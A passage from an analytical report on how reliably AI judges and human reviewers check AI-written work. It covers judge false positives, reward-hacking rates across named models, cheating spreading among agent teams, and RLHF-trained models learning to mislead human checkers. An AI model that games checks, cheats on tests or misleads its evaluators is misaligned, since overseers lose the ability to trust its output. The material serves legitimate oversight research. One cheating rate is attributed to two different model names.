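Even a test of a judge on AI-written work can go out of date once a model has trained against that judge or kept submitting answers until the judge accepts one. The table shows a simple case with 1,000 attempts at an ordinary problem and 1,000 at a hard one.

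| | Ordinary problem | Hard problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right, and the judge accepts | 600 | 5 |
| Wrong, and the judge rejects | 380 | 975 |
| Wrong, but the judge accepts | 20 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 2% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 97% | 20% |

The judge has a lower false positive rate on the hard problem, where it accepts only 2% of wrong answers. But if developers train the solver until it produces only accepted answers, as in the earlier sharpening example, four in five of its answers will be wrong. The false positive rate will have risen to 100% without any change in the judge.

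Letting the solver revise its work can make this worse. Suppose it rewrites the 975 rejected answers to meet the judge's objections, and 5 become right while 100 become convincing but are still wrong. The judge now accepts 130 answers, of which 10 are right, or 8%. This can happen even if the solver isn't trying to deceive the judge, because revision removes the errors the judge can detect and leaves the rest.

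*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system by Huang and Yang in which a model wrote a mathematical proof, then revised it over many rounds in response to a grader's criticism. On 28 of 30 Olympiad-style problems, the system produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks in five separate readings. A grader that had a reference solution judged most of these proofs completely wrong.

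Five readings did not help because they all missed the same errors. Dang and colleagues instead had their system pick out the unproved claims that a stalled proof depended on. The system gave each claim, and its opposite, to a copy of the model that had not seen the proof. If the copy proved the opposite, that result signalled to the solver that its approach had failed.

With this and other changes, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the 30 problems rose from 24% for a single attempt to 86%. The best version, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 88% at about $9 a problem. An automatic grader with reference solutions assigned these scores, and human experts who graded complete runs by two Gemini models largely agreed with it. The system runs without human labour, but someone had to write the reference solutions to test it.

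### How often models cheat

Selection can also teach a model to look for ways to satisfy the scoring without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. Some models do this far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests agents on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table combines the tracker's published rates with other tracker rates reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

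| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be chance, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance. If a reviewer caught 80% of cheats by any model, about 0.2% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would contain an undetected cheat, compared with 13% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Choosing a different model to do the work could therefore matter more than improving the reviewer.

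A model that rarely cheats can still make honest mistakes, and a judge with blind spots can accept them. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The institute (AISI) found that simply asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

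Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and 34% even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Teams of agents that share records should probably leave rejected work out of them, or at least hide it from other agents.

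### Judges from other families

One way to reduce correlated errors is to use a checker from another model family, which Lu and colleagues found gave the largest gains. But models from different families can still make similar mistakes. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

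The formula shows why the benefit is small. When both models miss 10% of faults, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of faults that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that misses only 5% of faults lowers that share to 2.9%. The checker's accuracy can therefore matter more than its model family.

These results may understate the benefit for longer work, because Gorbett and colleagues' models judged only ready-made statements. Lu and colleagues' checkers read complete solutions, in which a model may recognise and accept its own line of reasoning.

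A checker from another model family needs no human labour for each piece of work, but people still have to label a sample to find out which checker is best for the job. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), estimates of how much judges' errors overlapped stabilised after about 200 labelled items. At ten minutes per item, labelling that many would take a few days.

### Panels of judges

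Kohli tested what happens when several judges vote. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The ground truth was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

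The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In two similar tests with other material, the best judge beat the panel. The same happened in the Colombian law study, where a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Users need labelled examples to know in advance which model is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for those who have none.

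A more cautious approach is to accept only unanimous verdicts and send everything else to a person. In Kohli's test, the judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, or about 29. If their errors had been unrelated, they would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People would still have had to judge the other 681 items, so the panel would have saved about a third of the human labour and left about 29 errors unreviewed.

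This was a hard test for a panel because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on. On easier material, judges would agree more often and leave fewer items for people to review. But the errors they shared would still go unreviewed, as happened with the flawed proofs that all three of Grayzel's judges passed.

People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to four to six independent votes. The estimate treats people as interchangeable and takes its ground truth from the same group, so it may make them look better than they are. Still, it suggests that adding a person to a panel could help more than adding another model, even if the person is no more accurate.

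### Running the work

Running a program or an experiment gives a result that doesn't depend on either model's judgement, so this is a good remedy for shared errors and self-preference. It doesn't remove selection pressure, because a model can still learn to cheat on the test.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 automatically checked hacking exercises. Under normal instructions, 41.5% of runs passed, but models solved the exercise without cheating in only 26.1% of runs, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. To confirm every pass, a person would have had to examine about two runs in five.

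Stricter instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under them, so their effect has to be tested for each model.

The better the test captures what people want, the less work this leaves them. With a formal proof, they may only have to check the statement being proved. With ordinary software, they have to write the tests, stop the agent from interfering with them, and review some of the code that passes.

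### Auditing a sample

People can find out how well a judge is working by checking a random sample of the work it accepts. Suppose it has accepted 10,000 pieces of work and 6% are wrong. An auditor who checks 400 of them at random should find about 24 errors, and can estimate the error rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. At ten minutes each, the audit takes 67 hours, while checking everything would take nearly 1,700.

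The audit measures the error rate but leaves around 576 errors in the other 9,600 pieces, and the owner has to decide whether that is tolerable. Rare, serious errors are also hard to rule out by random sampling. If 300 random items contain no serious errors, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, we would need about 3,000 items with no serious errors.

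A model judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to measure performance. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut that number by more than half. The auditor in the example would still need at least 200 labels.

Auditing the work most likely to be wrong would be more efficient. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false statements that two models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of material, when given one false statement and one true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, this fell to about 65%. An auditor could use such a detector to choose part of the sample, but would need to choose the rest at random to catch errors the detector misses.

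Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. They ask each model to judge both a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both, they must share at least one error. Depending on the dataset and models, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors the models shared in their text answers. It can't detect a shared error when both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

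Audits have to continue after the judge goes into use. If developers retrain the maker on work that the judge accepted, the judge's old error rate no longer applies. If they also train the maker on the auditor's verdicts, it may learn what the auditor overlooks.

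## How well people check AI work

Those audits underestimate the error rate when the auditor misses errors. Suppose the auditor misses 30% of the 24 errors in the sample of 400. They will find about 17 and estimate an error rate of about 4%, when the true rate is 6%. Missing that many is realistic, since students in one experiment accepted 30% of the wrong programs when they had ten minutes to check each one and could run it.

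### What code reviewers catch

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested how well OpenAI's contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and recorded them, so that the researchers knew what reviewers should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the programs, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each review. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

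The contractors had looked for bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, so the test did not obviously favour the models. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular code libraries. They think some people could have beaten the models, but these reviewers were typical of the ones OpenAI used.

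The models reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial faults more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. But they didn't find more bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This fits Leike's point that a person can confirm a suspected bug more easily than find one.

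McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no criticism did so in 6% of cases. Some of the difference is because CriticGPT had picked out the more doubtful answers, and some may be because people tend to agree with a criticism they have just read.

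All of this work involved GPT-4-era models and short programs. Models have since become much better at finding bugs, so similar reviewers would probably do even worse today compared with the models.

### Output that has learned to win approval

The selection problem that affects AI judges also affects human ones. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they build a model that predicts what people will approve of and train the chatbot to score well on it. If people approve some wrong answers, the chatbot can learn to give more like them.

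In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people check the work of two small models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model in two ways, one using predictions of people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using predictions of chatbot users' preferences. They rewarded the second model for passing two very simple tests, because their human checkers tended to judge code that way. People then checked work that the models produced before and after the training.

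| Work and training signal | Time to check | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers, trained on verdicts on arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, trained on chatbot users' preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, trained on simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. After the first kind of training, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, although guessing between each question's two options would have been wrong half the time.

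Before training, the model's errors were often easy to spot, for instance because it argued for one answer and finished with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so checkers gave up on understanding the logic and relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed them all. Checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

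Time pressure accounts for much of the high error rate. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The answer key came from people with no time limit, so people could do the task given enough time.

Both models are tiny by current standards, so their exact rates are weak evidence about today's models. The more useful finding is that when Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the work was correct, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. Developers can train models this way for much of mathematics and programming, but not where the only available signal is whether people like the work, as with most judgement.

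### Explanations that persuade

A checker who can't test a piece of work may ask the AI to explain it. That is risky if the AI is better at persuading than the checker is at noticing errors.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

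AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. When more of their partner's claims were false, listeners were hardly any more likely to feel that it had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In a separate experiment, AI also influenced what people did with their own money, raising more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

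These people were giving opinions, with no duty to catch mistakes and no program to run, so a careful reviewer with good tools should do better. Someone who reads an AI's case for funding one research proposal over another is in a position more like theirs. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but that is little help to a checker who gives a verdict straight after reading.

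Limiting the length of explanations is an easy precaution, but it may also cut useful information. Asking for evidence that the checker can test, such as the two prime factors of a large number, is better, because the value of that evidence doesn't depend on how well the AI argues.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that looked for it in doctors whose training should have made them less prone to it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases, with the option of consulting GPT-4o. One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions to which the researchers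 had added serious errors.

About 70% of both groups consulted the AI, and the physicians with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite having taken the course. But the trial compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better without AI. That depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice, which the trial couldn't measure because the researchers chose the errors.

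Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest. The students did not appear to reliably tell whether AI's influence was helping or harming them. This is a concern for organisations that have junior staff check AI work, since the people who benefit most from AI's help may be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

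### Rare errors and lost skill

As AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

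More accurate AI can leave fewer undetected errors even when checkers miss a larger share of its errors. If those rates applied to 1,000 pieces of AI work, a checker would miss 35 of 500 errors in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. The checker would look at the same number of pieces in both cases, but would catch 465 errors in the first and only 7 in the second.

Some airport scanners add fake images of weapons to keep the staff alert. An employer could likewise add known errors to the work that people review. This would also measure how many errors reviewers miss, which few employers know.

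Checkers can also lose their skill through lack of practice. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to point out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

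Changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. But if most of the fall reflects lost skill, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients. Losing a skill matters a great deal if the doctor is there to catch what the AI misses, and less if the AI is always available and does the job better.

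### Work that takes days to check

Longer tasks make all these problems worse. METR rates tasks by how long skilled people need to do them. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models' abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

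Measuring how well people do can be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The models might outgrow the test within a few months.

Automatic scoring works only for some kinds of task, so METR has added open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

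The second result is recent evidence that people still have an advantage in some kinds of judgement. The first mainly shows that models can't yet produce what METR's researchers want, and as with Epoch AI's staff, a newcomer might struggle with that too. But both kinds of test need experts' attention, and the supply of that doesn't grow as models produce more. Someone reviewing a week's worth of programming in an afternoon is in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' readers, who had three minutes for a long passage.

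### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening provides the best test of handing part of the checking to AI in a real service. Sweden's standard procedure is for two radiologists to read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The final results appeared in the Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

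The trial involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, about half of them in the AI group, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. For this group:

1. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

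The researchers followed the women for two years to count the cancers that each procedure missed. They recorded interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so nobody could have seen them. But the measure doesn't depend on any reader's opinion, so it is better ground truth than most studies of AI judges have.

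The table combines these results from AusDoc with the false positive result from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The figures for workload and cancers found come from earlier analyses of the trial, described in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading compared with double reading |
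|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | No higher rate |
| Interval cancers | 12% fewer |
| Interval cancers of generally more aggressive types (non-luminal A) | 27% fewer |
| Large tumours among interval cancers | 21% fewer |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% less |

The reduction in workload is close to the 50% that dropping the second reader would have achieved. Fewer people looked at most mammograms, and the service found more cancers.

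The trial showed that the new procedure was no worse, which is what it was designed to test. The 12% fall in interval cancers is less certain because these cancers are uncommon, so chance could explain some of the difference. Finding extra cancers at screening is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, but the fall in aggressive interval cancers is encouraging on that point.

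MASAI shows that AI can replace much of a second reader's work. The trial didn't test whether the remaining reader is needed, because a radiologist read every mammogram. According to AJMC, the trial took place in one country, covered a single round of screening, and might have had different results with less experienced radiologists. A single round is also too short to show whether radiologists lose skill, as the Polish doctors may have.

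### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision, much as a human checker does.

The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

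| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---:|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI nearly always looks helpful when the comparison is only between people who have it and people who don't. The loss was in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a checker does. Creation tasks showed a gain, but it came from only 34 measurements and might be zero.

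This standard is a little harsh because the better performer is chosen after the scores are known, and the higher of two scores is partly luck. But this luck can't explain why the result changes direction depending on whether people or AI did better alone.

In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

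Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the second difference to −0.20. The researchers included only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models were probably well behind today's. They also did only small checks of the agents' work.

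The newer analysis also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. The explanations may have simply persuaded people to accept the answers, which would raise their scores if the AI was usually right, even if they didn't evaluate the explanations well.

### When adding a person helps

Whether a person improves on AI alone depends on how many of its errors they correct and how many of its right answers they spoil:

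accuracy with the person = a + (1 − a) × c − a × w

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers per hundred than they corrected. With the birds, the AI made 27 errors per hundred answers, and people corrected at least 17 of them.

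Suppose a person corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers.

| AI alone | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled answers | AI with the person |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 12 points | 3.5 points | 78.5% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.5 points | 89.5% |
| 98% | 0.8 points | 4.9 points | 93.9% |

This person's checking improves the results when the AI is right 70% of the time, stops helping when it is right about 89% of the time, and does harm at 98%, even though the person is just as good at checking throughout. If they also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, their checking stops helping at a lower AI accuracy.

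Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some often do more harm than others. If letting through one of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, the same reviewer is still worth having when the AI is 98% accurate. When a reviewer wrongly rejects an answer, the result is usually a delay if they can only send the work back for another attempt, but an error if they can replace the answer themselves.

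To find out which case applies, an employer has to test the AI both alone and with a person. Researchers seldom do this. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only 54 of 451 experiments tested the AI alone.

Adding a person improves on AI alone when the person is better than the AI at the cases they decide, or knows something the AI doesn't, as when the nurse knows that two colleagues can't work together. A person who is worse overall can still help by taking a separate part of the job, such as removing false alarms from an AI's list of bugs. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but this doesn't prove that dividing it was the cause.

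Adding a human checker makes the results worse when the AI is clearly more accurate and the checker can overrule any of its answers without new evidence. Rushed checkers who approve nearly everything do less damage, but they add little except cost and a false impression that someone has checked the work.

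## The cost of checking and the jobs of those who check

Whether people keep checking work depends on how much they cost as well as how well they do it. An employer may use AI output unchecked because a careful human check costs more than the mistakes it would prevent, or accept a weaker AI check because it costs almost nothing.

### When better prediction makes judgement more valuable

Agrawal and colleagues argue that cheaper prediction makes some human judgement more valuable, and their 2018 model shows which kind. Suppose a company can keep selling its old product and earn $50,000, or launch a new one that earns $80,000 if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, with both equally likely. Without a forecast, launching would earn $40,000 on average, so the company keeps the old product.

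Judgement in this model means noticing something the forecast leaves out. A manager might spot an opportunity that would raise the new product's earnings in a strong market to $120,000, or a hidden cost that would cut them to $40,000.

| | No forecast | Certain forecast of strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| Company's plan | Keep the old product | Launch the new one |
| Manager spots an opportunity | Launches instead, gaining $10,000 on average | Launches anyway, so no gain |
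| Manager spots a hidden cost | Keeps the old product anyway, so no gain | Cancels the launch, gaining $10,000 |

Better forecasts make spotting hidden costs more valuable and spotting opportunities less valuable. This favours checkers, whose job is largely to find reasons not to go ahead.

But a manager who is equally good at both becomes less valuable in this example, because the forecast recommends a launch only half the time. Better forecasts make such a manager's judgement more valuable only if the possible loss from launching is more than twice the possible gain, and here the loss is $50,000 and the gain $30,000. These results depend heavily on the definition of judgement, as the same economists' 2025 model shows. In that model, spotting opportunities is the only skill that always becomes more valuable.

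The 2018 paper treats judgement as something only people could do at the time, but its conclusion explains how that might change. Each time a manager cancels a launch because of a hidden cost, the machine gets an example to learn from. With enough examples, it can predict the manager's objections. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an employer might have the machine make more recommendations to collect more of these responses.

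They also warn that workers may sabotage the training if they expect the machine to replace them, that people may refuse to share private information, and that some events happen too rarely for a machine to learn from. Rarity is probably less of an obstacle now, because a language model can draw on what people have written about similar events.

### A race between two costs

Catalini and colleagues expect AI to acquire much of this judgement, and think the lasting shortage will be of time to check. A manager who can recognise good work from one AI agent can't do the same for a hundred agents at once. For each task, their model compares two costs:

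cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good. An error that stops a program from compiling shows up in milliseconds, while the result of an investment in a new company takes years. Experience lets a checker predict the result sooner.

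An employer automates a task if doing so costs less than paying a person to do it. The employer pays for a check only if it costs less than the checking budget, the most that a check of that task is worth to them. This gives four zones:

| | Check costs less than the budget | Check costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
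| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that is too costly to check |

The formula probably overstates the cost of checking slow work, because a checker doesn't have to work during the whole wait for a result. Catalini and colleagues count the wait because someone remains responsible for the work until the result is known. But that is a cost of carrying risk, which an insurer can spread over thousands of cases.

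### A task that costs too much to check

Suppose a water company needs reports on which pipes to replace. An engineer who earns $50 an hour takes 20 hours to write one, which costs $1,000. AI writes one for $2, but 5% of its reports contain a serious mistake. Each mistake leads to flooded homes, which costs the company $2,000 and its customers $20,000.

A newcomer would need 40 hours of tests to find out whether a report is right. The engineer has four times a newcomer's experience, so the check takes 10 hours and costs:

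$50 × 40 / 4 = $500

Mistakes cost the company an average of $100 per report (5% of $2,000), so it won't pay more than $100 for even a perfect check. It uses the reports unchecked, at an average cost of $102 including mistakes. Customers lose another $1,000 per report on average, twice the price of the check that would have protected them.

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the example.

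| Change | Cost of a check | Budget | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | $500 | $100 | Nobody checks |
| The company has to pay for customers' losses | $500 | $1,100 | An engineer checks |
| Better sensors cut feedback time to 6 hours | $75 | $100 | An engineer checks |
| Engineers have half the experience for the same pay | $1,000 | $100 | Nobody checks |
| AI offers a $1 check that catches 60% of mistakes | $1 | $60 | AI checks |

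The last row is AI checking, the shortcut that worries Catalini and colleagues. It lowers the measured cost, but the checker may make the same errors as the AI that did the work. They therefore add a penalty to their model that makes AI's work drift away from what people want much faster. They assume this penalty is large and don't estimate it from data.

In the example, the AI check misses 40% of mistakes but still saves the company and its customers $660 per report compared with having no check, which was the situation before. Even a company that had to pay for all the harm would choose the AI over an engineer who catches every mistake, because the average total cost would be $443 instead of $502. The engineer would be the better choice if the AI caught less than about 55% of mistakes.

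AI checking can therefore still be useful despite shared errors, but an employer has to know how many mistakes get through. If the water company believed that its $1 check caught nearly every mistake, it might start using AI for decisions about dams.

### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues think that automation will also reduce the supply of people who can check. They call one cause the "missing junior loop". Juniors learn a trade by doing its routine work, and AI is taking that work over. In the simple version of their model, experience settles at this level:

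experience = (time on routine work + time on practice) / rate at which experience fades

Suppose the water company's engineers spend 40% of their time on routine work, and experience fades by 10% a year. Their experience settles at 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, the figure in the example. If AI takes over three-quarters of the routine work, their experience falls to 1, and checking a report costs $2,000. To get back to 4, engineers would have to spend 30% of their time practising on simulated cases, which someone would have to pay for.

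There are early signs that juniors are losing work. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, mentions research cited by Catalini and colleagues in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles fell by about 16%. That figure doesn't measure skill, and nobody will know for years whether this generation has too few good checkers.

The model also assumes that people learn nothing from checking. This seems too strong, since a junior who compares the AI's reports with what the repair crew finds underground will learn a lot about pipes. One who only approves reports may learn very little, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that even experienced doctors can lose skill when they work with AI.

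AI may also help with training. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated cases to teach people faster than ordinary work does, because a trainee can see more unusual problems in less time. But they note that if a simulation captures a job perfectly, AI can learn the job from it too.

Buyers can make the loss of skill worse. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models a market where checking work costs buyers more than it is worth to them. They stop trying to distinguish work that took years of learning from cheap work that looks similar, and pay the same for both. Skilled producers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and the average quality falls. Buyers lose out only if the skilled work was better, but the producers who leave might also have become the next generation of checkers.

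Catalini and colleagues call the other threat the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects a contract, reviews a program or rates an answer, the result can be used to train a system to do the same job. Experts as a group might do better if they all refused to sell this data, but each of them gains by selling it, because someone else will sell similar knowledge if they don't.

DeepSeek's proof verifier is a real example, since it needed mathematicians' scores only early in its training. The curse is likely to work more slowly where work is judged by what people want, because developers then have fewer sources of ground truth besides people themselves.

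The two threats partly offset each other. In the model, experts' verdicts make it cheaper for AI to produce work, but they can also train AI to check it. If AI becomes good at checking, a shortage of human experts matters less. The danger is that AI learns enough from experts to take over the juniors' work, but not enough to replace the experts when they retire.

### Whether human checking has to stay expensive

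Catalini and colleagues describe the cost to verify as limited by human biology. But in their own formula, that cost can fall if results come sooner or if better tools let a checker do more in an hour, and they recommend investing in both. Their claim is more plausible as a warning that the cost of checking won't automatically fall as fast as the cost of production.

In some work, AI and other software have already reduced the time people spend checking. Radiologists in the Swedish trial spent less time on it, and people had to check only a short statement for the Riemann proof.

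In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham expects the same to happen in most office work. He predicts that documents will come with checklists showing what AI has verified, such as whether a memo's citations are accurate or a tax return follows each rule. He also thinks AI may be relatively better at refereeing papers than at writing them. The evidence on research proposals gives some reason to doubt this, but checking citations is a much easier task.

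Cunningham's sketch of a search model shows why employers want cheaper checks. Suppose each idea is worth between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and a company must pay to learn an idea's value before using it. The company can check ideas one at a time, stop whenever it likes and use the best one it has found.

| Cost of checking an idea | Expected profit with 1 idea | Expected profit with 10 ideas |
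|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | $48 | $79 |
| $32 | $18 | $20 |

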